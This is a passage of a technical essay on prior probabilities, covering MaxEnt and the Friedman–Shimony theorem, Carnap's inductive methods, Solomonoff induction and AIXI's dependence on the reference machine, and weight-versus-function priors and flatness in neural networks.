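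Friedman answers that the statements are equivalent only for someone who already accepts MaxEnt, which is the point in dispute. A gambler who has tossed a die 10,000 times and found an average of 3.5 knows something that a gambler who has never seen the die does not. The objection to MaxEnt comes from what happens to the probability of the middle outcome when the expected value turns out to be different, not from both gamblers giving each face 1/6.

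According to Friedman, D. Gage and David Hestenes made a related argument. They derived an expected value from the equal probabilities, as anyone would, and then restated this as certainty that the expected value is correct. Friedman objects that the derived value is only a provisional estimate. He doesn't see how evidence could ever establish a different value if the reasoner were already certain of this one, and MaxEnt would then serve no purpose.

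Gage and Hestenes also objected to how Friedman and Shimony had defined what the reasoner learns. The 1971 paper describes it as evidence that her expected value will be r after the update. Gage and Hestenes found this unclear and argued that MaxEnt requires the well-defined proposition "the expected value is r". Friedman replied that the problem is in Jaynes's rule, because no finite amount of evidence can fix an expected value exactly. He therefore tried a version where the evidence only places the value between two limits. If the limits include 3.5, MaxEnt leaves the faces equally probable. If they don't, it selects the distribution whose mean is the limit nearest to 3.5. These are the same distributions as before, so the theorem still applies. The reasoner now has to be certain that the limits will include 3.5, which means no report will ever change her probabilities.

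In 1972, the physicist Arthur Hobson defended the conclusion itself. He applied MaxEnt to whole sequences of tosses rather than to a single toss. With no further information, this makes every sequence equally probable and the tosses independent, so the long-run average is 3.5 with probability 1. Hobson regarded this certainty as only the best prediction from the available data, which could be wrong if the data left out something important, such as a weight near one face.

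Shimony replied with an argument about the die's centre of mass. If the reasoner knows only that the die is a cube with one to six spots on its faces, then for all she knows, its centre of mass could be anywhere inside the cube. If it is nearer to one face, the opposite face will come up more often. The long-run average is exactly 3.5 for only a small part of the possible positions, perhaps a part with no volume. To be certain that the average is 3.5, she would have to assign zero probability to all the other positions. Shimony considered this unreasonable even by Jaynes's standards, since Jaynes wanted people to acknowledge their ignorance.

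This is hard to answer well. Hobson's certainty comes from treating the tosses as independent, which the given information doesn't establish. Independence is a bad default for repeated tosses of one die, because any loading affects every toss, though it looked sensible for rain in Oslo and a late train in Rome. Hobson could deny that his theorem applies to a single die, but Shimony points out that this wouldn't help Jaynes, because the 1971 theorem applies MaxEnt only to single tosses and never assumes that they are independent.

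Shimony (1993) later wrote in *The status of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that he and his collaborators did this work partly to criticize the principle, but also to find its unstated presuppositions and so learn when people may legitimately use it.

### Conditioning on long sequences

The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued for a positive connection between MaxEnt and conditionalization. In *Maximum entropy inference as a special case of conditionalization* (1985), he used a space like Hobson's to recover the MaxEnt distribution by ordinary conditioning. Yu illustrates the method with a die whose expected score turns out to be 5. The reasoner lists all 6^N sequences of N tosses and gives them equal probability. She then excludes every sequence whose average is not close to 5 and finds how often each face occurs in the remaining sequences.

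For three tosses, ten sequences average exactly 5. Three of them contain a three and two sixes, six contain a four, a five and a six, and one contains three fives. A toss picked at random from these sequences is a six with probability .4. The table gives the results for sequences of several lengths that average exactly 5.

| Tosses in the sequence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
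| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | .100 | .200 | .300 | .400 |
| 10 | .015 | .035 | .075 | .146 | .268 | .461 |
| Limit of long sequences (MaxEnt) | .021 | .039 | .072 | .136 | .255 | .478 |

The procedure uses only conditioning, and its limit is exactly the MaxEnt distribution. Skyrms's space also satisfies the Friedman–Shimony theorem, because nearly all long sequences of fair-die tosses average close to 3.5. The probability of an average of 5 or more over 1,000 tosses is below 10⁻¹⁸⁴. The reasoner can still condition on such an average, because its probability is positive for any finite number of tosses.

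As with Jaynes's concentration theorem, the gambler learns only about the recorded tosses, and the next toss still has a 1/6 probability of being a six. Skyrms has therefore shown that MaxEnt can describe a toss drawn from a long sequence with a known average, but predicting a new toss requires a model in which the old tosses are evidence about it.

### Predicting the next toss

Jaynes took the average of the observed die tosses as the expected score of the next toss and then applied MaxEnt. Seidenfeld proved that no exchangeable model reproduces Jaynes's predictions. In an exchangeable model, the probability of a sequence of tosses depends only on how many times each face occurs, not on the order. Bayesians usually model repeated tosses this way, which lets a gambler learn about a die's loading from past tosses.

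The conflict appears after one toss. If the toss is a six, Jaynes's rule makes the expected score of the next toss 6, so the next toss must also be a six. A six followed by a five then has probability zero, and by exchangeability so does a five followed by a six. If the first toss is a five, the rule makes the expected score of the next toss 5, and without sixes this is possible only if the next toss is also a five. The same reasoning applies to a four, a three and so on, so the die must always repeat its first score. Jaynes's rule contradicts this, since after a single five it gives another five a probability of only .255.

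Longer runs don't help. Let A be the average of N tosses and X the score on the next toss, and suppose that the expected value of X given A always equals A. Write v for the expected value of a squared score and c for the expected value of the product of two different scores. Exchangeability makes c the same for every pair of tosses. The expected value of X × A is therefore c, and it must equal the expected value of A², which gives

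c = ( v + (N − 1)c ) / N,

and hence c = v. The expected squared difference between any two scores is 2v − 2c, or zero, so all the tosses must again show the same face. This argument doesn't assume a uniform prior, so the gambler can't avoid the result by starting with different probabilities for the faces.

She can reproduce MaxEnt only in the limit of an infinitely long run, by using a prior over loadings of the kind that Porta Mana described. If she is certain that the die's chances follow an exponential curve, she can learn which curve from the long-run average. But by the Friedman–Shimony theorem, her probabilities before the first toss can't match MaxEnt's uniform ones unless she is certain that the die is fair. For example, if she thinks that the die is equally likely to have a mean of 2.5 or 4.5, her initial probabilities must be .201 for a six and .140 for a three.

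### Harmless, or a problem for everyone?

Yu defends Skyrms by arguing that the Friedman–Shimony theorem is either harmless or a problem for every way of enlarging the space. In Yu's analysis, the prior over the faces, the rule that conditioning is supposed to match, and the prior over the reports constrain one another, so fixing any two restricts the third. Concentrating all the probability on 3.5 is an extreme restriction, but Yu argues that it doesn't differ in kind from the restrictions that other rules impose. A critic who rejects all such restrictions has to give up enlarged spaces, and then conditionalization can't respond to an expected value.

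As Yu says, every enlarged space includes opinions about the possible reports, but that doesn't make them all equally bad. One of Yu's own examples spreads probability evenly over all possible loadings of the die. This space also gives each face 1/6 on the first toss, but the expected score varies around 3.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.65. A reasoner who uses it can learn that the die is biased. Her answers differ from MaxEnt's, but the theorem doesn't force her into certainty.

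Yu also invents an arbitrary rule for comparison, which divides all the probability between the two faces nearest to the expected score. A mean of 4.6, for example, gives .4 to a four and .6 to a five. Nobody would recommend this rule, yet it is compatible with real uncertainty about the report. A reasoner who follows it could think that the expected score is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and her probabilities would average to 1/6 for every face. MaxEnt allows less uncertainty about the report than this rule does, and the general point about restrictions doesn't explain away this specific fact about MaxEnt.

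Yu's objection to one remedy is stronger. A critic might demand that all values of the expected score be equally probable beforehand. The reasoner would then have to give up either her uniform prior over the faces or a fixed rule for responding to the report. She would also need another formula for reports about the variance, and perhaps one for each further kind of report, whereas MaxEnt treats them all alike. But a critic of MaxEnt need only ask for a prior that gives some probability to the die being biased.

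The claim that the theorem is harmless depends on the difference between having a probability of zero and being impossible. Yu argues that a reasoner who gives 3.5 a probability of 1 has not ruled out other values, which is correct in general. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a line, every exact point has a probability of zero, yet the dart hits one of them. Yu mistakenly attributes this to the space of infinite sequences being countable, meaning that its members could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The space is uncountable, and in a countable one the points couldn't all have a probability of zero, because their probabilities have to add up to 1.

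Each exact point on the dart's line has a probability of zero, but every interval has a positive probability, so someone who learns roughly where the dart landed can condition in the usual way. But for infinite sequences of die tosses, every range of averages that excludes 3.5, such as 4.9 to 5.1, has a probability of zero, so the usual ratio is 0/0 even for an approximate report. Skyrms avoids this by conditioning on finite sequences and letting their length grow. This gives a definite answer, but only because the reasoner never doubts that the tosses are independent and the faces equally probable.

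A small doubt about whether the die is fair changes the result. Suppose she gives a probability of one in a billion to the hypothesis that the die shows only fours and sixes, each half the time, and otherwise believes that it is fair. She then learns that 1,000 tosses averaged exactly 5. The trick die produces that average about 2.5 percent of the time, and a fair die less than once in 10¹⁸⁴ trials. The odds in favour of the trick die are now more than 10¹⁷³ to 1, so she gives a recorded toss a probability of .5 of being a four, where MaxEnt gives .136. Here too, she had not ruled out an average of 5, but her answer now depends almost entirely on a hypothesis that she had thought extremely improbable.

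## Learning from a sequence, and priors over computer programs

Applying MaxEnt to whole sequences, as Hobson did, prevents a reasoner from learning. Suppose a device will print 1,000 digits, each a one or a zero, and the reasoner knows nothing else about it. MaxEnt then assigns equal probability to all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The device prints 999 ones. Two sequences remain possible, one ending in a one and the other in a zero. They were equally probable from the start, so after conditionalizing, the reasoner still assigns a probability of 1/2 to the last digit being a one, as she did before the device printed anything.

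### Carnap's two methods

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap regarded this result as a reason to apply the principle of indifference differently. *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (Carnap, 1955) considers four balls drawn from an urn, each black or white. Carnap's Method I gives each of the 16 possible colour sequences a probability of 1/16. His Method II gives each possible number of black balls, from zero to four, a probability of 1/5, then divides that equally among the sequences with that number. The four sequences with exactly three black balls therefore get 1/20 each, and the six with exactly two get 1/30 each.

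| First three draws | Next ball black, Method I | Next ball black, Method II |
|---|---|---|
| Black, black, black | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Black, white, black | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| White, white, white | 1/2 | 1/5 |

Carnap rejects Method I because it violates the principle of learning from experience. Under this principle, other things being equal, an event should be more probable the more often similar events have occurred in similar circumstances. He finds this so obvious that it might not need stating, but notes that Charles Sanders Peirce, Ludwig Wittgenstein and, in one chapter, Keynes had all proposed Method I.

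Method II gives the same predictions as a uniform prior over the unknown probability that a digit is a one. Under this prior, each possible number of ones in n digits, from 0 to n, has probability 1/(n + 1). After s ones in n digits, the probability that the next digit is a one is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. After 999 ones in a row, this probability is 1000/1001.

Both methods depend on how the reasoner divides the possibilities. If the balls are blue or white, Method II gives "all four are white" a probability of 1/5. If she distinguishes dark blue from light blue, there are 15 possible combinations of color counts, and the probability falls to 1/15. Under Method I it falls from 1/16 to 1/81. Carnap's solution is to allow only one division, based on all the properties that the reasoner can distinguish or wants to. This makes either method consistent, but someone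 with sharper eyesight would start with a different prior. Carnap also found that infinitely many other consistent methods satisfy the principle of learning from experience, so the principle rules out Method I but doesn't determine which method should replace it.

### What MaxEnt needs in order to learn

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* places Jaynes close to Carnap, because both looked for initial probabilities on which evidence could have an objective effect. But Jaynes regarded the independence that MaxEnt produces as a merit. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes considers a reasoner who knows only the expected number of successes in a series of trials. If the expected proportion of ones is .7, MaxEnt gives a sequence with r ones a probability proportional to exp(λr), with λ = log(.7/.3). After normalization, this is

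.7^r × .3^(1000 − r),

the usual formula for independent tosses of a coin with a .7 chance of heads. The reasoner expects a one with probability .7 at the start, and still does after 999 ones.

Jaynes explains that the tosses come out independent because the information concerned individual trials and not any link between them. If the reasoner knows of a link, she has to put it into the equations herself, for example by also fixing how often each pair of neighbouring digits should occur. For long sequences, MaxEnt then produces a Markov chain, in which the probability of each digit depends on the one before it. If ones and zeros are equally common and a digit should match its predecessor nine times in ten, the probability of a one after a one is .9. But this probability is the same after 999 ones as after a single one, so she still learns nothing about the device.

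MaxEnt does produce learning if a constraint gives every possible number of ones a probability of 1/1001. Entropy is then highest when sequences with the same number of ones are equally probable, which is Method II. MaxEnt can therefore reproduce Laplace's rule, but only if the reasoner supplies the assumption that makes learning possible, and someone who knows nothing about the device hardly has that information.

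Alternatively, she could add the device's unknown bias to her list of possibilities, with the digits independent once the bias is given. Each digit is then evidence about the bias, and so about the other digits. However, she must not then maximize the entropy of the bias and the sequence together, because a fair device produces the most uncertain sequences and the maximum would therefore favour biases near 1/2. With a uniform background measure, the density for a bias θ is proportional to exp(1000 h(θ)), where h(θ) is the entropy of one digit in nats. Before she sees any digits, almost all the probability lies between .45 and .55. After 999 ones, the probability that the next digit is a one is about .78. If the device were going to print 10,000 digits instead, that probability would be only about .55, although the number of digits still to come is no evidence about the bias. She can avoid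 this problem by choosing a prior for the bias alone and then conditioning on the digits, as Jaynes did with the impurity atom.

Even Laplace's rule can't establish a law, such as that the device always prints ones. After 999 ones, it gives a probability of 1/2 that the next 1,000 digits are all ones, and about .001 that the next million are. It gives the law itself a probability of zero, and neither further digits nor minimizing relative entropy can raise that.

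To learn laws, a reasoner therefore has to give them some probability at the start. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther, shows how to do this for statements in a rich logical language. It builds "non-dogmatic" starting distributions over interpretations, which are the possible ways of making the language's sentences true or false. It then uses minimum relative entropy to fit such a distribution to prior knowledge, which may include a law such as "all electrons have the same charge". Entropy is used here to revise a prior, and the ability to learn has to come from the starting distribution.

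### A prior over programs

Laplace's rule also misses patterns that don't affect proportions. If the device alternates between ones and zeros, then after 1,000 digits the rule still gives a probability of 1/2 that the next digit is a one. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to detect any pattern a computer could generate.

His prior uses a universal machine, a computer that can imitate every other computer when it receives the right instructions. Imagine feeding the machine random bits, each a fair coin toss. The chance that the input begins with a particular program s, of length ℓ(s) bits, is 2^(−ℓ(s)). The prior probability of a sequence x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

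P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(s)).

The sum runs over the minimal programs that make machine U print x, meaning those that wouldn't print x without their last bits. To predict the next digit, the reasoner conditions on x, so the probability that a one comes next is P_U(x1)/P_U(x).

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) describes a much simpler machine that copies its input to its output. It gives each sequence of n digits a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, which is Method I. Solomonoff's prior also starts from equally probable bits, but uses them as the input of a universal machine rather than as the output. A patterned sequence is then more probable than a patternless one because it has a shorter program.

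One can also write a prior of this kind as a weighted average of the distributions that programs can compute:

ξ(x) = Σ w(μ) μ(x), with w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)).

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source μ, the length of its shortest program. The average can't be smaller than any one of its terms, so ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μ(x) + K(μ).

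The left side is the total logarithmic loss of someone who predicts with ξ. It exceeds the loss of someone who knows the true source by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence is. If the source is a fixed pattern, someone who knows it loses nothing, so the total loss is at most K(μ) bits. Each time the person predicting with ξ gives the actual digit a probability of 1/2 or less, they lose at least one bit, so this can happen at most K(μ) times.

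The table compares total losses over 1,000 digits. It supposes that the shortest programs for the two patterns have 20 and 30 bits.

| Prior | Total loss if every digit is a one | Total loss if ones and zeros alternate |
|---|---|---|
| All sequences equally probable | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| MaxEnt, expected proportion .7 | 515 bits | 1,126 bits |
| Uniform over the bias | 10 bits | 1,005 bits |
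| Solomonoff's prior | at most 20 bits | at most 30 bits |

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's predictions exactly. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces this to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made against Carnap in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of 1/2 or less. A program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence has a computable pattern, but the predictor never learns it. A method that learns every computable pattern therefore can't be computable. Programs can approximate Solomonoff's predictions ever more closely, but their users can't tell how close the approximation is.

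Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the prior works. The convergence proof needs every source to have a positive weight, whether or not that weight reflects simplicity. This seems right for the long run, but the weights determine how long the reasoner might take to learn a source. She could lose up to 1,000 bits before she learns one with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

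### What the invariance theorem guarantees

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, just as a sentence's length depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(μ) − K_V(μ)| ≤ c

for every source μ. The theorem holds because each machine can run the other's programs after reading a compiler, which adds a fixed number of bits.

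To see what a constant of 100 bits can do, suppose machine V first reads 100 bits. If they are all zeros, it runs machine U on the rest of the input. Otherwise, it copies the rest of the input to its output. V is universal, because 100 zeros turn it into U. For a sequence x of n digits, its prior is

P_V(x) = (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) × 2⁻ⁿ + 2⁻¹⁰⁰ × P_U(x).

Someone who uses V starts out almost certain that Method I is correct. Suppose the device prints only ones, and U has a 20-bit program that does the same. If we ignore U's other programs, the probability that the next digit is a one changes as follows.

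| Ones so far | Probability of another one, using V |
|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | .500 |
| 110 | .500 |
| 120 | .750 |
| 130 | .9995 |

The theorem guarantees that predicting with V loses at most 100 bits more than predicting with U. Over a million digits, that averages at most 0.0001 bits per digit. Over the first 100 digits the guarantee is useless, because someone who always assigns probability 1/2 to each digit also loses only 100 bits. If V required a million zeros instead of 100, its user would learn almost nothing from the first million ones. The theorem allows this because it sets no upper limit on c.

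Sterkenburg points out that the difference in complexity per digit between two machines goes to zero if we fix the machines and let the sequence grow, but can be as large as we like if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines. A scientist with a given set of data has a fixed sequence, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a poor choice of machine will do her little harm. Program length plays the same role here as the number of cases per face in Seidenfeld's die, and the Halpern–Koller theorems already gave us reason to expect that a prior that allows this much learning would depend on a language.

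### An ideal agent that never recovers

A predictor that starts with a bad machine eventually recovers, but an agent might not. In 2000, Hutter defined AIXI, an ideal agent that applies Solomonoff's approach to environments that respond to actions and give rewards. AIXI assigns each computable environment a weight based on program length, conditions on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter argues that AIXI could learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent, although no computer can run it exactly.

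Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI's behaviour depends on the reference machine. They take any computable policy, a rule for choosing actions, however foolish. They then define an environment ν that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments, ξ, as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it zero reward for ever. For a small number ε, the new prior is

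ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory permits, and some universal machine generates this prior.

While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so no observation changes their relative weights. The threatening environment ν keeps a weight of 1/(1 + ε), which is .990 if ε is .01. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most .0099 from deviating, because deviating earns a reward only if ν is not the true environment. It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than .01 from doing so. Suppose its task is to predict binary digits, with a reward for each correct answer, and the policy gets only every third digit right. AIXI will earn a third of the possible reward forever, while an agent that guessed at random would earn half.

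Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Requiring the reference machine and any alternative to have short compilers for each other wouldn't exclude a dogmatic prior with a simple policy. If ε is .01, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary one. The compiler in the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the policy, and a simple policy adds little. A predictor that switched to a machine with a seven-bit compiler for the old one would lose at most seven more bits in total, but AIXI can lose most of its reward from the same difference.

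The reason is that a predictor sees the next digit whatever she predicted. A hypothesis that keeps giving low probabilities to what happens loses weight, and she eventually stops relying on it. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth, but AIXI never tests its belief that deviating from that policy leads to zero reward, so more data of the same kind can't correct that belief.

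Leike and Hutter construct another bad prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. The prior comes from a machine on which each program begins with m bits that determine which of the agent's actions to reverse before passing them to the environment. Every pattern of reversals is equally probable, so every action has the same expected reward for AIXI. This example seems less worrying, because every program on the machine is longer than m bits, and the effect disappears if the agent lives longer while the machine stays the same.

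The choice of machine also affects measures of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed scoring an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when an ordinary machine defines that weighting, while an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum under some other machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the universal machine.

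One remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding a method such as Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were the true one. With the weights above, the agent would pick an environment other than ν about once in 100 draws. It might then deviate from the policy and discover that it still receives rewards.

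But the threat might be real. Leike and Hutter note that the exploring agent BayesExp, which eventually does well on average in every computable environment, has to take actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also meet that standard by falling into a trap, because even the best action available there earns very little. Exploration frees the agent from a bad prior by making it try some actions that the prior predicts will go badly, but if the prior is good, those actions can be worth avoiding.

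### Proposals for choosing the machine

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural choice of universal machine without relying on anyone's judgement. He modelled universal machines simulating one another, with probabilities that depend on the length of the compiler, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged. Leike and Hutter report that no such distribution exists. Requiring a short compiler on some trusted reference machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the reference machine.

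*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone adopt the same "Schelling point" machine, one that people would expect each other to choose. They could still write programs in their preferred languages, with the interpreters counted as part of their background information. Small machine-dependent constants would then apply to everyone, and the effect of each person's background information would appear explicitly in the error bounds. This would be useful for comparing different people's results, but it wouldn't show that the patterns in the world have short programs on the agreed machine.

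Young instead averages over universal machines. A hyperprior H gives each machine a weight, and the probability of a sequence is

P_H(x) = Σ H(U) P_U(x).

After observing a set of sequences, the reasoner gives more weight to the machines that made them probable. Her average excess error goes to zero as the data set grows, so experience can partly make up for a poor initial choice. But Young also proves that the priors built by averaging over all the machines are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors. Averaging is therefore equivalent to choosing one machine, and someone still has to supply H.

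Another option is to accept only the conclusions that hold for every machine, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) does. One such conclusion is that if every digit so far has been a one, the probability that the next is also a one approaches 1 as the sequence grows. This avoids an arbitrary choice of machine, but it gives no prediction after any particular number of digits. If machine V required 2,000 zeros instead of 100, it would be as universal as any other machine, but after 999 ones its user would still give another one a probability of about 1/2.

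The choice of machine matters more for a predictor that only approximates Solomonoff's prior. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on one machine's mixture and tested on another's. With the exact prior, changing the machine adds at most c bits to the total loss. The guarantee for a trained predictor concerns its average error, using the training machine's weights for the sources. The test machine can give a source up to 4^c times as much weight, so sources that hardly counted in training can dominate the test. The guarantee keeps its form and doesn't weaken as the sequences get longer, but its constants grow exponentially with the length of the compiler. 4^c is about a million for a 10-bit compiler and about 10⁶⁰ for a 100-bit one.

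## Priors in neural networks

A prior over computer programs depends on the machine that runs them. A neural network raises a similar problem because builders can describe it by its weights, the adjustable numbers that multiply its inputs, or by its function, the output it gives for each input. Researchers usually put the prior on the weights, although users care about the function. Every prior over weights implies a prior over functions that can look very different.

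### From weights to functions

The usual prior for a neural network's weights is an independent normal distribution for each weight, centred on zero. MaxEnt gives the same prior when the mean of each weight is fixed at zero and its variance is also fixed. These constraints put w and w² in the exponent, which makes the density normal, and the weights are independent because no constraint links them. As with any continuous quantity, the result depends on the scale on which a uniform distribution is treated as neutral, which here is the scale of the weights themselves.

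A uniform prior over a network's weights can produce a non-uniform prior over the functions it computes. For example, the network f(x) = w₁w₂x can compute only straight lines through the origin, with slope w₁w₂. If the two weights are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the slope also lies between −1 and 1, but it is more likely to be near zero because it is small whenever either weight is small. For t between 0 and 1, the slope lies within t of zero with probability t(1 − log t), compared with t for a uniform slope. Multiplying more weights concentrates the slope further near zero.

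| Weights multiplied together | Slope within .1 of zero | Slope more than .5 from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .100 | .500 |
| 2 | .330 | .153 |
| 3 | .595 | .033 |
| 5 | .916 | .001 |

Normally distributed weights give a similar result. If w₁ and w₂ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the slope w₁w₂ also has mean 0 and variance 1. Applying MaxEnt directly to a slope with that mean and variance would give a normal distribution, with a .080 probability that the slope is within .1 of zero and a .003 probability that it is more than 3 from zero. With normal weights, both probabilities are higher, at .218 and .020.

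The difference shrinks in a wide network that adds many such products and scales the total to keep its variance at 1, because a sum of many independent terms is nearly normal. So the function prior depends on the network's architecture as well as the distribution of its weights.

### Many weight settings, one function

Most networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights that lead into a ReLU doubles its output, and halving the weights that lead out of it cancels the change. In the network f(x) = w₁ReLU(w₂x), the weight pairs (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (100, 0.01) therefore all give the same function.

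*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) points out that a prior respecting this symmetry would be proportional to 1/(w₁w₂). This prior has the same form as Jaynes's prior for an unknown rate and is also improper. Bayesian neural networks rarely use it. The standard normal priors give the pair (1, 1) a density about 2 × 10²¹ times that of (10, 0.1).

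This causes no inconsistency if we add up the probability of all the weight settings that compute the same function. This sum is impractical to compute for a large network, so researchers often rely on measurements at the single setting that training found. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a test for such measurements. If a quantity can change while the function stays the same, it is a property of the weights and not of what the network learned.

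Flatness fails this test because rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function the network computes. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed in 1997 that a network performs well on new data if it sits in a large region of weight space where the error is nearly constant. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used the rescaling symmetry to argue against this idea in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁w₂, the correct slope is 1, and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The greatest curvature at a perfect solution is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1), about 100 at (10, 0.1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01), although all three settings generalize identically.

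Measuring the volume of the low-error region doesn't help either. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. In the example, the region is a strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 that narrows too slowly to have a finite area. Dinh and colleagues trace the problem to older arguments that used relative entropy to justify flatness, even though flatness depends on the choice of parameters and relative entropy does not.

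One response is to measure volume in weight space by a bell-curve prior, whose total is 1. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the chance that a randomly initialized network would behave almost exactly like a trained one. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they get about one in 10 to the power 360 million, although they don't know how accurate their estimates are. They also trained an image classifier to do well on its training data and badly on other images. It occupied a smaller volume than a normally trained one, as one would expect if simple functions that generalize take up more of weight space.

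Other researchers have changed the definition of flatness. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses Fisher information, the quantity behind Jeffreys's prior. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats equivalent weight settings as a single point before measuring flatness. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), whose measure is unaffected by rescaling layers, notes that measures with the same invariance can still differ in how well they track generalization.

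*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pairs of measures, each made up of a measure of sharpness (the opposite of flatness) and a measure of complexity. The study checked how often a network that was both flatter and simpler than another also had a smaller gap between its training and test losses. With suitable pairs, this relationship held in a wide range of settings. Measuring complexity from the network's outputs on a fixed set of examples gave more robust results than measuring it from the weights. The plain size of the weights worked in some cases, such as standard training with a penalty on large weights. The rescaling argument proves that this measure can fail, but training doesn't necessarily produce the lopsided weights that make it fail.

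### Approximations that respect the function

The same symmetry helps explain a long-standing failure of the Laplace approximation in Bayesian deep learning. The approximation places a bell curve around the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where the loss barely curves. In the two-weight example, the loss at (1, 1) has no curvature in the direction that raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount. The approximation therefore spreads along a straight line in that direction, but the equivalent weights lie on a curve. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by t gives a slope of (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t², so a sample at (2, 0) has a slope of 0, although a slope of 1 fits the data.

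Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) show in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* that this is why sampled networks often fit even their training data badly. An existing remedy replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights, which at (2, 0) gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the correct slope. Roy and colleagues instead take many small random steps, recalculating at each one which directions change the network's predictions. They compared the methods on new images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FMNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10).

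| Method | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on FMNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the bell curve | .146 | .098 | .717 |
| Linear approximation | .926 | .862 | .863 |
| Many small steps | .987 | .906 | .905 |

Each dataset has ten classes, and the bell curve did little better than guessing on the first two. It did better on CIFAR-10 partly because Roy and colleagues had to use a much narrower prior there to get meaningful samples. The networks were small, with 44,000 to 270,000 weights. The many-step method also takes longer to run. The results are good evidence that respecting the symmetry improves the approximation, but they don't show which prior to approximate.

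### Priors set directly on functions

A builder can also put a prior on the function the network computes. *laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for Laplace approximations, calls it "virtually impossible" to formulate a good prior on weights, because nobody can interpret them. It offers Gaussian-process priors instead. A Gaussian process treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal, with correlations that the builder chooses. For example, a builder who expects a repeating pattern can choose high correlations between the function's values at inputs one period apart.

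Several methods can get a network to follow such a prior. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) adjusts the nonlinear functions and weight prior of a shallow, wide network until the network behaves like the chosen process. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) trains part of a network to reproduce functions drawn from a reference process. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) represents beliefs about a function as the joint distribution of its values at chosen inputs.

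These priors remove the dependence on weights, but the builder still has to choose a scale for the inputs. Suppose the prior correlation between a drug's effects at two doses is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the doses. If the builder measures distance in milligrams, the correlation is .607 both between 1 and 2 milligrams and between 9 and 10. If she uses the natural logarithm of the dose, the two correlations are .786 and .994. A pharmacologist may have good reasons to prefer one scale, and can discuss that choice more easily than a prior on the weights of a hidden layer.

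### Prior-fitted networks

The designers of a prior-fitted network express their prior as a program that generates artificial datasets. TabPFN, the best-known example, makes predictions from tables, such as a patient's diagnosis from a list of measurements. Its program draws a random structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus noise, and generates a table from it. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), TabPFN was trained on about 130 million such datasets. For each one, the network is given some complete rows and trained to predict the missing answers in others.

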